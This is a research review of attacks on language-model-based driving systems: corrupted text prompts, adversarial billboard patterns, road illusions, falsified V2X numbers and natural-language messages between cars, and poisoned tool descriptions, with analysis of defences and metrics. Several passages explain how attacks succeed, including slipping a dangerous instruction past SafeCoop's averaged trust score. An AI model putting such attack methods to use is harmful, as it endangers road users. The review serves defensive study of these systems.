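In the open-loop part, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded samples and counted a success if any version worked. Another language model scored the reasoning. It split each sentence into the object that matters, its relation to the car, the risk it implies and the planned action, then rated how much each part differed from the answer to the clean text. A trajectory attack succeeded if it added more than 1 metre to the average distance between the predicted path and the recorded one.

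| Open-loop goal | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reasoning (overall) | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Reasoning at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No reasoning at all | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Trajectory error more than 1 metre larger | 33.6% | 11.5% |

The abstract's figure of 89 percent comes from this part of the study and is the rate at which attacks changed the object's relation to the car in Alpamayo 1's reasoning. All these rates are upper limits, because an attacker on the road could not try 100 versions of the same moment. Random variation in the model's answers may also account for some successes, and submitting the clean text 100 times would show how many.

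The trajectory attack on Alpamayo 1 succeeded more often with longer text, rising from 15.4 percent of samples with 12 tokens to 53.0 percent with 51. Clean text with an openly dangerous request had little effect, and the average trajectory error fell slightly. The model may be reacting more to unfamiliar strings of characters than to what the text means.

### Excess deviation

For the closed-loop part, Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran 50 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim. At every step the model received one randomly corrupted version of the text, and the attacker did not search for a better one. Even an unattacked car strays from the recorded path in such a simulation, so the researchers subtracted its error from that of the attacked car:

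excess deviation at time t = d(attacked car, recorded car) − d(unattacked car, recorded car)

Here d is the distance between the two positions at time t. If the unattacked car is 0.8 metres from the recorded position and the attacked car is 1.5 metres from it, the excess deviation is 0.7 metres. The attack counted as successful if the excess stayed above 0.5 metres for at least four consecutive steps. A large excess at a single step might be a brief fluctuation, and an average over the whole run could hide a late failure.

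By this measure, the attack succeeded in 72 percent of the scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 48 percent with Alpamayo 1.5. With a threshold of 3 metres, the rates were 32 and 20 percent.

Subtracting the unattacked error is clearly better than attributing the whole deviation to the attack, but it leaves three problems. First, two unattacked runs can differ, and one subtraction does not remove that difference. A tester could find the rate of false successes by scoring a second unattacked run as if it were an attacked one. Second, the measure ignores direction. If the unattacked car is 1 metre to the left of the recorded position and the attacked car is 1 metre to the right, the subtraction gives zero although the cars are 2 metres apart. Third, the measure compares positions at the same moment, so a car that drives the correct path slightly late can count as a success for the attacker. At 10 metres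 per second, a lag of 0.05 seconds produces half a metre of error.

The 72 percent corresponds to 36 scenes. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added only about three or four collisions, depending on whether the researchers selected the runs by trajectory or by reasoning. Cars under attack also left the road or entered the wrong lane 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average. The effect on Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to judge, because it often left the road without an attack and some attacks reduced the number of such cases.

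### When the reasoning and the trajectory disagree

In the closed-loop runs, the attack changed the reasoning in 48 to 62 percent of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44 percent with Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the reasoning the researchers scored. An appendix table gives much higher rates for what the paper calls its default setting, 78 to 90 percent with Alpamayo 1 and 76 to 82 percent with Alpamayo 1.5, without explaining the difference. The trajectory figures agree throughout the paper.

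Changes in reasoning and changes in trajectory were only weakly related. In the open-loop samples, the trajectory often stayed almost the same despite large changes in reasoning, and some large trajectory errors occurred with nearly unchanged reasoning. The share of Alpamayo 1's predicted paths that hit another road user fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points when attacks changed its reasoning, but rose by 5.8 points, to 15.6 percent, when they changed its trajectory.

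One possible explanation is that the trajectory depends mainly on the images and only slightly on the written sentence. Another is that the scoring model scores a harmless change, such as naming a different car as the reason to slow down, as a large one. A tester could separate these explanations by replacing only the sentence and checking whether the trajectory changes to match. Until someone runs that test, developers cannot rely on a safety monitor that checks the written reasoning to catch a bad trajectory.

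As a defence, the researchers used a simple program to clean the text before it reached the model. The program put the text in lower case, removed symbols and matched misspelled words to a short list of known words. This cut the attacks' success rate in changing the model's reasoning from 83.6 to 42.8 percent and added almost no delay. Cleaning the text does not stop a correctly spelled false statement or an altered image. For a standing instruction, storing a protected copy in the car would be simpler.

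### Patterns on billboards

An attacker can reach the camera input more easily than the text input. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compares three camera-based systems using printed patterns placed in CARLA: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. LeapVAD lists critical objects, such as pedestrians, in a separate step before it decides what to do.

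In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h while someone walks across. A one-square-metre pattern on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other scenario, a car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a two-square-metre billboard pattern is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier. A search program produced each pattern with about 6,000 queries, keeping the changes that moved the model's answer towards the unsafe one.

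| Model | Unsafe advice without an attack | Unsafe advice at the crossing | Unsafe advice beside the barrier | Pedestrian mentioned without and with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 percent of the attacked video frames and gave unsafe advice in 68.4 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so in at least 16.6 percent of frames it mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating. Beside the barrier, the same calculation gives an overlap of at least 27 percent of frames for every model. The true overlap could be smaller, because the researchers searched the descriptions for keywords, so a sentence such as "there are no pedestrians" would also count as a mention.

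The unsafe advice lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, taken half a second apart. Waiting for three to five frames to agree would therefore not have helped. The patterns worked less well at close range, but a car at 30 km/h needs about 7 metres to stop, so correct advice in the last few metres would come too late.

The evidence that the three designs differ is weaker. Their combined rates lie between 73.5 and 76.0 percent, with uncertainties of 2 to 3 points. OmniDrive has the lowest rate, yet Fernandez and colleagues call it the most vulnerable at the distances where the car has to decide. They mention querying Dolphins during the search, so it is unclear whether the other two models faced patterns made for them. A comparison with an arbitrary pattern of the same size would also have been useful, because random colours accounted for most of the effect of one patch that Li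 and colleagues tested.

The paper describes the experiments as closed-loop, but it reports only what the models recommended. It gives no figures for braking, steering or collisions, so readers cannot tell from the rates how often the car would have hit the pedestrian.

### Shadows and tyre marks

A car can also misread a road that nobody has tampered with. For *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 94 CARLA scenes with shadows, reflections, tyre marks and other features that look like lane markings. These are faults, not attacks, but they show how much a misleading road surface can affect a driving system with a language model.

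The researchers tested LMDrive closed-loop in eight scenes, five times each, starting 5 to 10 metres before the illusion. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. The failure rate was 77.5 percent with the illusions and 11.25 percent without them. In one scene, marks resembling a rail led the car to crash at the roadside. The percentages may be shares of video frames, like one result from the same paper's test of openpilot. They are probably not shares of runs, since 11.25 percent of 40 runs would be 4.5.

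Zhang and colleagues also gave four other driving VLMs questions about the road. ChatGPT scored each answer out of 100 for how closely it matched the expected one. The illusions lowered this score by only 2.03 points on average, and Dolphins had the smallest drop, at 1.39 points. But when Dolphins and a LLaMA model together controlled a small robot vehicle, the robot completed 23 of 40 runs without illusions and only 4 of 40 with them.

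The comparison is not exact, because the two tests used different scenes and the robot had extra software. A plausible reason for the gap is that a question-answering score gives partial credit to an answer that is mostly right but misidentifies the lane line, while a car using that answer follows the wrong line. The score also doesn't account for response time or any chance to correct the mistake as the car moves.

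The researchers' defence uses difficult images in training and adds a protective phrase to the prompt. It raised the question-answering score by 3.82 points. That score is a poor measure of driving, so the defence still needs a closed-loop test.

### Trajectories from recorded drives

Predicting a trajectory is closer to driving than answering questions is, but a test on recorded data is still open-loop. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) altered recorded city drives from the nuScenes dataset in 11 ways. Six imitate bad light, weather or motion blur. The other five change the prompt through corrupted letters, missing words, an added driver command, cabin conversation or a malicious text. They compared five VLM-based systems, including their own, with two that use no language.

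The systems failed under different kinds of prompt corruption. Corrupted letters raised the average trajectory error of DriveVLM, which reasons in several steps, from 0.69 to 1.83 metres but barely changed RoboDriveVLM's. Missing words raised RoboDriveVLM's error from 0.39 to 1.35 metres but had little effect on DriveVLM's.

The malicious text appeared harmless at first. RoboDriveVLM's error rose by just 0.01 metres, and its collision rate even fell, from 0.14 to 0.10 percent. But the system gave no usable trajectory in 2,916 cases, about half of the frames, and the averages leave these out. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply each result by a penalty:

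score = (error with corruption / error without) × (1 + unusable answers / all samples)

With the penalty, the collision score for the malicious text is 101 percent, almost the same as with no attack. The penalty can at most double a result, so a low collision rate among the usable answers can cancel it out. If the model produces no trajectory for half a drive, what would happen on the road depends on the fallback, and a recorded drive cannot show that. It would be clearer to report the unusable answers separately and then run the fallback in a simulator.

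The researchers' defence adjusts the model on 32 test samples before the main test. The model produces one trajectory from the camera, one from LiDAR and one from all its sensors, and the software trains the model towards the trajectory it gives the highest probability. This reduced the unusable answers under the malicious text from 2,916 to 32 and halved the error with missing words. But the defence needs samples of the disturbance in advance, and an attacker can choose a new disturbance. A car that kept retraining itself this way could also learn from false inputs, the kind of parameter drift Yang and colleagues warned about.

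### One altered number

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, attacked a model that works entirely from text. They trained Llama-2-13B on recordings of German motorways to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds and whether it will change lanes. The prompt lists the lanes, the car's motion, and the speeds and distances of up to eight neighbouring vehicles. The attacker can change one number about one neighbour by up to 10 percent, for example by falsifying a V2X message.

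A search program tried a few dozen changes for each of 1,000 samples and kept the most damaging. The average position error after four seconds rose from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. The F1 score for lane changes, which combines missed and false predictions, fell from 92 to 81. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The extra 20 centimetres are small compared with a motorway lane, but the lane-change errors could matter more. The share of lane-keeping cars that the model correctly recognised fell from 100 to 76 percent under attack. A planner that received the false predictions might brake for cars that were not changing lanes.

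These results probably overstate what an attacker could do in traffic. The search compares each prediction with the path the car actually took, which nobody knows at the time. The attacker would also have to finish dozens of queries before the traffic changed. But the search often chose the speeds of cars ahead, and false speeds were the only attacks that clearly increased collisions in the experiment by Gaber and colleagues.

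Higher accuracy did not make the models more resistant to attack. The smaller Llama-2-7B's F1 score fell from 87 to 80 under attack, which left the two models almost equal. A 13B model trained for less time dropped from 90 to 84. These gaps are small and come from single training runs.

Training the model to write out its reasoning helped more. Its F1 score fell from 95 to 88, and its position error rose by 12 percent instead of 29. Wang and Liu suggest that reasoning spreads the model's attention over several numbers, so that one false value matters less. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, think that a corrupted prompt in DriveVLM causes errors that build up from one reasoning step to the next. Reasoning may therefore help against a single wrong number and hurt when the whole prompt is corrupted, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Reasoning also takes longer, and neither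 study accounted for the effect of this delay on the car's driving.

### Earlier agents and their memories

The idea of using a language model to catch false perception data dates back to at least 2024. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, first tested four agents that receive the scene as text: Agent-Driver, DiLu, GPT-Driver and LLM-Assist. They altered the list of detected objects in 66 CARLA scenarios by adding, removing, relabelling or moving objects. In 63 percent of cases, the attacks led to decisions that would cause a crash or traffic violation.

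In one scenario, the attack turned a stop sign into a 100 km/h speed-limit sign. Agent-Driver's memory supplied similar drives in which keeping the same speed had been correct, so the agent did not slow down. Nobody had tampered with the memory, but it held only ordinary drives, which were a bad guide to driving under attack. DiLu received no earlier frames and decided to accelerate. GPT-Driver detected the sign change but did not brake.

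Song and colleagues then built Hudson, an agent whose prompt asks the model to look for contradictions, such as a stop sign that moves, a 100 km/h limit on a school street, or a car that vanishes between two frames. When the model finds one, it is supposed to use the earlier frames to estimate where the objects really are. Hudson chose a safe action in 86.4 percent of the attacked cases with GPT-4, 80.0 percent with Gemma-1.1-7B and 73.9 percent with Llama-3-8B. All three models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

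Here too, detecting an attack more often did not mean responding to it better. When the attack added a false stop sign, GPT-4 flagged the scene in 90 percent of cases but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13 percent. It usually judged stopping to be safer, which is reasonable if the sign might be real. When the attack moved a pedestrian into the car's path, GPT-4 flagged only 25 percent of the scenes but still chose a safe action in 72.5 percent. A benchmark that scored only detection would have rated GPT-4 higher on the false stop sign, where it responded worse.

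Hudson's car never carried out its decisions. The researchers scored the action chosen at the last of seven frames, mainly by the time to collision with nearby vehicles. The first four frames always contained only true data, so the model could compare the false frames with them. At the junction with the parked van, a false report could arrive before the car had any true information about the crossing road.

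The researchers also assumed that an attacker could change values in the scene description but could not write their own text. This assumption is reasonable for a car that fills in a fixed template from its own sensors, but it does not hold for the vehicles in SafeCoop, which accept sentences from other cars.

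## Attacks on vehicles that cooperate in natural language

A vehicle that accepts sentences from other vehicles gives an attacker more options than one that accepts only numbers in a fixed template. The attacker can describe a hazard that doesn't exist, give a plausible reason for it and suggest how the receiver should react. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on language-model drivers in CARLA. The study is a joint test because the traffic, the falsified messages and the language models all run in one closed loop.

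### Why vehicles would exchange sentences

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models*, list limited perception and poor coordination among the main weaknesses of language-model drivers that work alone. Such a driver cannot see behind a parked van or ask an oncoming car whether it will give way. Vehicles can reduce both weaknesses by exchanging information, but researchers disagree about what the vehicles should send.

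| What vehicles send | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | The receiver can analyse everything itself | Too much data for the radio channel |
| Internal features of a neural network | Less data | Different manufacturers' networks cannot read each other's features |
| Lists of detected objects | Compact and easy to use | The receiver can hardly correct the sender's mistakes, and gets no reasons or intentions |
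| Sentences | Compact, and can include reasons and intentions | Ambiguous, slow to produce and open to manipulation |

In *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that vehicles should communicate in sentences. In fewer than 100 bytes, a vehicle can report that it is slowing down because a cyclist on the right shoulder looks unsteady. Any vehicle with a suitable language model could understand the message, regardless of manufacturer.

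The same research group built a system on this idea. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LangCoop*, report that a complete message takes less than 2 kilobytes, 96 percent less than sending camera images. That could still fill a busy channel. At 3 megabits per second, the lowest rate listed for the radio standard DSRC, a 2-kilobyte message takes

2,000 × 8 / 3,000,000 ≈ 0.0053 seconds

so about 19 vehicles sending ten messages a second would use the entire channel.

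For real-time driving, *LACO* (2026) proposes that vehicles exchange their models' internal states instead of sentences, because a model generates sentences slowly and loses information when it puts its internal state into words. In their position paper, Gao and colleagues reply that the delay comes from using language models at all, and that many developers want to use them anyway. They also accept that vehicles may need to send exact numbers, such as coordinates, alongside the text.

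### When a message becomes part of the prompt

A language model reads messages from other vehicles in the same prompt as its own instructions and observations, so it may follow an order contained in a message. A program that reads numbers from fixed fields would never do this. A digital signature does not protect against a dishonest sender who has valid credentials.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest copying how people handle it. A car should obey a police officer with valid identification, for example, but not a five-year-old. Certificates could identify the officer, but other software would still have to limit what each kind of sender may ask for. The paper leaves that to future research.

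A vehicle cannot check another vehicle's stated intentions when it receives them. A camera can show that a car is at the junction, but not whether it will keep a promise to wait there. This matters most when vehicles negotiate. According to *CoLMIN* (2026), an earlier system, CoLMDriver, already turns the outcome of negotiations into points for the car to drive through. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) warns that a malicious vehicle could hide its intentions or lead a group to agree on an unsafe plan. The vehicles in SafeCoop state their intentions but do not negotiate, so the study does not cover broken agreements.

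*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes Guarded-V2X, which tests text-level attacks on language models that handle V2X information. But Guarded-V2X assumes a trustworthy network and does not include driving.

### From one car's view to another's

SafeCoop uses LangCoop's driving software and adds a way to convert descriptions between viewpoints. One cycle works as follows:

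1. Each vehicle observes the road through its camera.
2. Its language model describes the scene, the important objects, where the vehicle is heading and what it intends to do.
3. The vehicle adds its position, speed and heading, and sends the message to other vehicles within 200 metres.
4. The receiver converts phrases such as "on my left" to its own viewpoint.
5. The receiver's language model combines the converted messages with its own images and description, and chooses an action.

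In the fourth step, a language model first turns the phrase into an object, a distance, an angle and a confidence value. For a vague word such as "nearby", it assumes a few metres and assigns low confidence. Ordinary geometry then moves the object into the receiver's frame of reference:

p_receiver = R × p_sender + t

Here p is the object's position, R accounts for the difference in heading and t for the distance between the two vehicles. A language model then turns the result back into a sentence.

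Suppose an oncoming car is 20 metres straight ahead of the ego vehicle and reports a pedestrian 5 metres to its left. Because the cars face each other, the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 5 metres to its right. The converted sentence would place the pedestrian about 21 metres away, 14 degrees to the right.

An attacker can make a true sentence false by changing the sender's reported position. If the message places the oncoming car 5 metres too far to the ego vehicle's right, the pedestrian appears 10 metres to the side instead of 5, and the ego vehicle may not slow down. A check of the wording would not detect the attack, because only a number has changed.

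The form of the model's final answer also affects the driving. In LangCoop's own tests, two cooperating vehicles drove through ten CARLA scenarios. Their driving scores were 5.0 and 1.3 out of 100 when the model listed points to drive through, and 33.1 and 48.8 when it gave speed and curvature. The vehicles exchanged camera images as well as text in this comparison, so even the best score is not evidence that text alone is enough.

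### Four kinds of attack

Gao and colleagues ran SafeCoop on 32 dangerous CARLA scenarios. Each had four cooperating vehicles, along with cars, cyclists and pedestrians that CARLA controlled. GPT-4.1-mini drove the cooperating vehicles and wrote the attacker's false text, and the larger GPT-4.1 ran the defence.

| Attack | What the simulator changes |
|---|---|
| Lost messages | Removes parts of messages, or blocks all messages between certain vehicles |
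| Delayed or replayed messages | Delivers an old message in place of the current one, or together with it |
| Altered messages | Changes the description, the stated intention, or data such as position and speed |
| Forged identities | Adds messages from vehicles that do not exist |

Some altered messages reported a false emergency, such as a motorcycle swerving into the lane, and others shifted the reported position of every object by almost 60 metres. The attacker could also add an instruction to break a traffic rule, give vague or contradictory directions, or mention the supposed driver's age, sex or skin colour. The paper gives one driving score for all of these attacks together, so it does not show which of them made the driving worse.

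The attacker used forged identities to strengthen another attack. For example, several invented vehicles could repeat one old message from different positions to fake a sudden traffic jam.

### What the driving scores show

| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km | Pedestrian collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperation | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
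| No cooperation | 34.72 | 55.71% | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Lost messages | 39.60 | 58.02% | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Altered messages | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Altered messages and forged identities | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Honest cooperation greatly improved the score, and every attack removed much of that gain. Altering messages without forging identities was the only attack that brought the score below that of vehicles that did not cooperate.

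SafeCoop's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction factor, which is 0.5 for a collision with a pedestrian and 0.6 for one with another vehicle. A car that finishes its route but hits another car therefore scores 60, the same as a car that covers 60 percent of its route without an infraction, although the collision is worse for safety.

The altered messages lowered the score mainly by keeping vehicles from finishing their routes. Dividing the driving score by route completion gives a rough average for the infraction factor, which was 0.78 with honest cooperation and 0.71 with altered messages. If the factor had stayed at 0.78, the score would still have fallen to about 33.

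Collisions with other vehicles hardly increased per kilometre. Because the vehicles covered about 40 percent less distance, they probably had fewer of these collisions per attempted route than without an attack. Collisions with fixed objects, however, rose from 0.15 to 0.41 per kilometre. Some vehicles may have stopped for invented emergencies while others swerved off the road, but the paper does not break down the failures.

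Lost messages had a milder effect on the driving score but led to the most collisions with both vehicles and pedestrians, at rates even higher than without cooperation. An attacker who wants to cause a crash may therefore do better by blocking messages than by rewriting them, and would not need access to their content. A partly missing message may be worse than none if the receiver takes a missing report to mean an empty road, though Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

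The paper and its appendices report no repeated runs or measure of variation. A change from total failure to a perfect result in one of the 32 scenarios would move the average by about 3 points, so the 4.4-point gap between altered messages and no cooperation could come from two scenarios. The drop of 25.6 points from honest cooperation is much harder to attribute to chance.

These models also drove poorly when the messages were honest, hitting another vehicle about once every two kilometres in scenarios chosen for their difficulty. A more capable driving model might react quite differently to the same attacks.

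### Why forged vehicles did less harm

The driving score rose from 30.31 without forged vehicles to 35.13 with three, 37.78 with ten and 35.51 with twenty, even though the forged identities should have made the altered messages more convincing.

Gao and colleagues think the additional text helped because it let the model do more computation before answering. To test this, they gave non-cooperating vehicles meaningless characters in place of messages. The score rose from 34.72 with no characters to 35.24 with 1,024 and 40.02 with 4,096.

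The result fits their explanation, but single runs are weak evidence for differences of this size. The forged messages might also have contradicted one another and made the model more sceptical. A better test would keep the prompt length constant and vary only the number of supposed senders.

If longer prompts raise scores by themselves, part of the gain from cooperation may come from the extra text that cooperating vehicles receive rather than the information in it. The content probably accounts for most of the benefit, since meaningless characters raised scores by at most 5.3 points, compared with 21.2 for honest cooperation. Altered messages would also look more harmful, because the vehicles that received them scored lower despite having longer prompts.

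### A defence with three checks

SafeCoop's defence examines each sender's message before the driving model receives it, and excludes senders it flags as suspicious. It runs three checks, each scored from 1 to 5. The paper calls these trust scores, although a higher score means more suspicion.

The firewall uses a language model to look for harmful information and malicious intent in the message. The perception check converts the sender's description to the receiver's viewpoint and compares it with the front camera image. The firewall and the perception check each score the message by its most suspicious part. The consensus check compares the message with those of other vehicles, with the receiver's own description and with the sender's earlier messages, and averages the three results.

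The total is the average of the three scores:

s = (firewall + perception + consensus) / 3

The defence excludes the sender if s is greater than 2.5. This rule has a weakness. Gao and colleagues want a single dangerous part of a message to be enough to flag it, which is why the firewall uses the highest score. But if the firewall gives a message 5 and the other checks find nothing wrong, the total is

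(5 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 2.33

and the message gets through. A dangerous instruction attached to an accurate description of the road could do exactly this. A rule that excluded any message with a firewall score of 5 would prevent it, at the cost of more false alarms.

The forged report at the junction could pass with an even lower total. "The crossing road is clear" contains no threat or order for the firewall to detect. The van blocks the camera's view of the road, and the perception check by design skips areas the receiver cannot see. If no other vehicle can see the road, the consensus check has nothing to compare the report with.

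### How much the defence recovers

The defence raised the driving score under altered messages from 30.31 to 51.27. This gain of 20.96 points recovered about 82 percent of the points lost to the attack. The paper's abstract reports it as a 69.15 percent improvement, measured relative to the attacked score. With forged identities added, the defence raised the score from 35.13 to 52.62.

The defence worked less well against delayed and replayed messages. It raised the score from 42.30 to 46.26, recovering about 29 percent of the loss, but collisions with other vehicles increased slightly. An old message was true when the sender wrote it, so it contains few signs of manipulation.

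Gao and colleagues do not report a run with the defence switched on and only honest messages, which would show how much useful information the defence discards. Their detection results do not show this either, because the F1 score combines missed attackers and false accusations in one number. The F1 score was 67.32 percent for altered messages with forged identities, 62.25 for altered messages alone, 51.05 for lost messages and 33.43 for delayed or replayed ones. A score of 67 could mean that the defence catches two-thirds of the attackers and is right in two-thirds of its accusations, or that it catches all of them but half of its accusations are false.

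The average time to the first detection was between 1.55 and 2.10, which the tables give in seconds but the appendix defines in simulation steps. If seconds is correct, a car at 10 metres per second travels 15 to 21 metres before the defence first identifies an attacker. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* notes more generally that rejecting a malicious message too late can still leave a vehicle in danger.

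The researchers also added the checks one at a time. Against altered messages with forged identities, the firewall alone brought the score to 49.29, and the other two checks added only 3.33 points. Vehicle collisions rose from 0.43 per kilometre with the firewall alone to 0.65 with all three checks, so the paper's statement that the full defence had the lowest collision rates is wrong for vehicle collisions under this attack. Against delayed and replayed messages, the firewall alone scored 41.00, slightly less than with no defence, and most of the improvement came from the perception check.

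The choice of language model made a large difference to detection:

| Model running the defence | F1 score | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.65% | 0.74 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.51% | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.32% | 0.98 s |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.35% | 2.81 s |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.48% | 0.73 s |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.85% | 1.01 s |

GPT-4.1-mini, the model that drove the vehicles, was almost useless at detecting attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate and nearly the fastest, so higher accuracy did not always mean slower detection. None of the six models met the limit of 20 to 500 milliseconds that Gao and colleagues give for real-time use, and newer models have since replaced them all. The comparison covers only detection, so it does not show whether a better detector would have made driving safer.

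### What the simulation leaves out

The simulator pauses until every model answers, so the defence's score of 51.27 does not reflect the delay it would cause on the road. SafeCoop also models the radio only as a 200-metre range, so buildings do not block messages and long messages do not fill the channel. In the lost-message attack, the simulator drops messages at random, whereas a real jammer would affect nearby vehicles for as long as it transmitted. Forged vehicles need no credentials. Researchers could add the missing radio effects with a network simulator such as ns-3 and check whether the ranking of the attacks still holds.

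The attacker in SafeCoop does not tamper with the cameras or other raw sensors. This favours the defence, because the perception check treats the front camera image as true. An attacker who showed the camera a false object and reported the same object by radio could pass the check. The paper also does not describe an attacker who adapts to the defence, for instance by keeping each message just below the threshold.

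All three checks rely on language models, so the defence may share weaknesses with the model it protects. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* recommends that safety mechanisms not depend on unrestricted reasoning in natural language. It also suggests recording the raw messages, the claims the model drew from them, the predicted paths and the options the model rejected. With such records, Gao and colleagues could have shown why vehicles that received altered messages failed to finish their routes.

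### Tampering with the tools inside one car

An attacker can also mislead a language-model driver without sending it a message. In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) attacked the library of tools that a driving system's language models can use, such as programs that detect the car ahead or predict where it will go. The models choose a tool by reading its description. The attacker, who might have compromised a software supplier, adds a harmful tool or rewrites a description.

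The agents in the multi-agent systems that Long and Li target are software modules inside a single car. In Agent-Driver, which Song and colleagues also tested, one module collects information about the surroundings and passes it to others for memory, reasoning and planning. If the first module selects a harmful tool, it may report that the road is empty, and the other modules then rely on that report. The module selected a tool with a manipulated description in 98 percent of cases, and one with an ordinary description in 18.3 percent.

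| Result for Agent-Driver | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 1.46 m | 10.52 m |
| Collision, or more than 3 m from that path | 15.5% | 86.3% |
| Collision, or more than 6 m from that path | 2.5% | 82.3% |
| Predicted path hits an object | 0.25% | 4.58% |

The attack clearly changed the plans. The 6-metre threshold is the more informative of the two because the system rarely crossed it without an attack. But most successes were deviations rather than collisions, and a deviation is not necessarily dangerous. For example, if the human driver continued at 10 metres per second and the system planned to stop at once, their positions would be 10 metres apart after one second. Long and Li also tested the attack only open-loop, on recorded drives from nuScenes.

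Defences that changed the prompts barely helped. Long and Li tried eight, including warnings about manipulation and clearer markings around tool results. They call the markings the strongest defence, with an attack success rate of 84.3 percent, but three others did better in their own table, and attacks still succeeded 78.7 percent of the time against the best of them. They conclude that developers need to check where a tool comes from and what it does. A manufacturer could approve a fixed set of tools and have the car reject any that had changed since.

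SafeCoop also depends on tools, including one that converts descriptions to the receiver's viewpoint. If an attacker tampered with that tool, the receiver would get the wrong positions for pedestrians and cars even from accurate messages. The perception check would then find that the messages did not match the camera image, and might exclude the honest senders. Neither study tested this combination.

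## Measuring harm and showing that the attack caused it

A crash during an attack does not prove that the attack caused it, because the car might have crashed anyway. Without any attack, the driving system that Xu and colleagues used to tune SafeBench crashed in more than three-quarters of the selected scenarios, and Gaber and colleagues counted 66 collisions in their simulated traffic. Subtracting the result of an unattacked run helps, as in the excess deviation measured for the Alpamayo models, but the tester still has to decide which differences count as harm and how many runs are enough.

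*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that builds V2X tests in CARLA and runs each car that relies on messages together with a twin that has true information. A failure counts only if the car fails and its twin does not.

### From the true world to the car's decision

The software separates what is true from what the car has been told. Information passes through six steps:

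1. The simulator holds the true state of the world, including every car's position and the colour of every traffic light.
2. Cars and roadside units turn parts of that state into messages, each with a time of creation.
3. The simulated radio channel delivers, delays or loses each message, depending on the distance and on buildings in the way.
4. The test software adds a fault, for example by dropping messages, changing their timestamps or freezing their content.
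5. The receiving car stores the latest value it has accepted for each item, such as the state of the next traffic light.
6. A safety application reads these stored values and chooses an action. It never sees the true state.

At the junction with the parked van, the true state contains a second car that is missing from the stored values. The software records the true state and the stored values every 50 milliseconds, so a tester can find when they diverged.

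Wu and colleagues tested six applications. Two deal with traffic lights, and the others with crossing cars, oncoming traffic during a left turn, a slow car ahead, and hard braking further up the road. All follow fixed rules. For example, the one for crossing cars stops the ego vehicle if it and another car would reach the crossing point within 3.5 seconds of each other.

### How old the information is

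Each application has a limit on how old its information may be. The age of information at time t is

Δ(t) = t − t̂

where t̂ is the creation time stated in the latest message that the car accepted. The limit is 0.3 seconds for the two applications that watch traffic ahead, 0.5 seconds for crossing cars and 1 second for traffic lights.

If a sender transmits every T seconds, each message takes L seconds to arrive and k messages in a row are lost, the age will reach at least

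kT + L

With messages every 0.1 seconds, a latency of 20 milliseconds and three lost messages, the formula gives 3 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.32 seconds, which exceeds the 0.3-second limit. The actual peak is 0.42 seconds, because the car waits another 0.1 seconds for the next message. With two lost messages, the formula gives 0.22 seconds and the actual peak is 0.32, but the age stays above the limit for only 20 milliseconds, which an application that checks every 50 milliseconds could miss. Three is therefore the smallest number of lost messages certain to have an effect. The software uses this calculation to reject tests that are too weak before it runs them.

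Missing messages are comparatively easy to handle because the age of the data rises when they don't arrive, and the application can then fall back on a cautious rule. For instance, the red-light application stops the car if it has no signal data when it has to decide.

A message's age does not reveal false content if the message arrives on time. Suppose a roadside unit's traffic-light data freezes on green while the light turns red. A message still arrives every 0.1 seconds with a current timestamp, so the age never exceeds 0.12 seconds and the car drives on. The formula also relies on the time stated in the message, not when the message was actually created, so an attacker with valid credentials could defeat the age check by putting a current timestamp on an old report.

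In a third kind of failure, the other car never sends a message because it has no radio, so the application cannot detect that the message is late. Wu and colleagues simulated three cars in a row, in which the first braked hard and the second blocked the third's view. When the second car passed on the warning, the third never crashed in ten runs. When it did not, the third car could react only once it could see the danger, and it crashed in seven.

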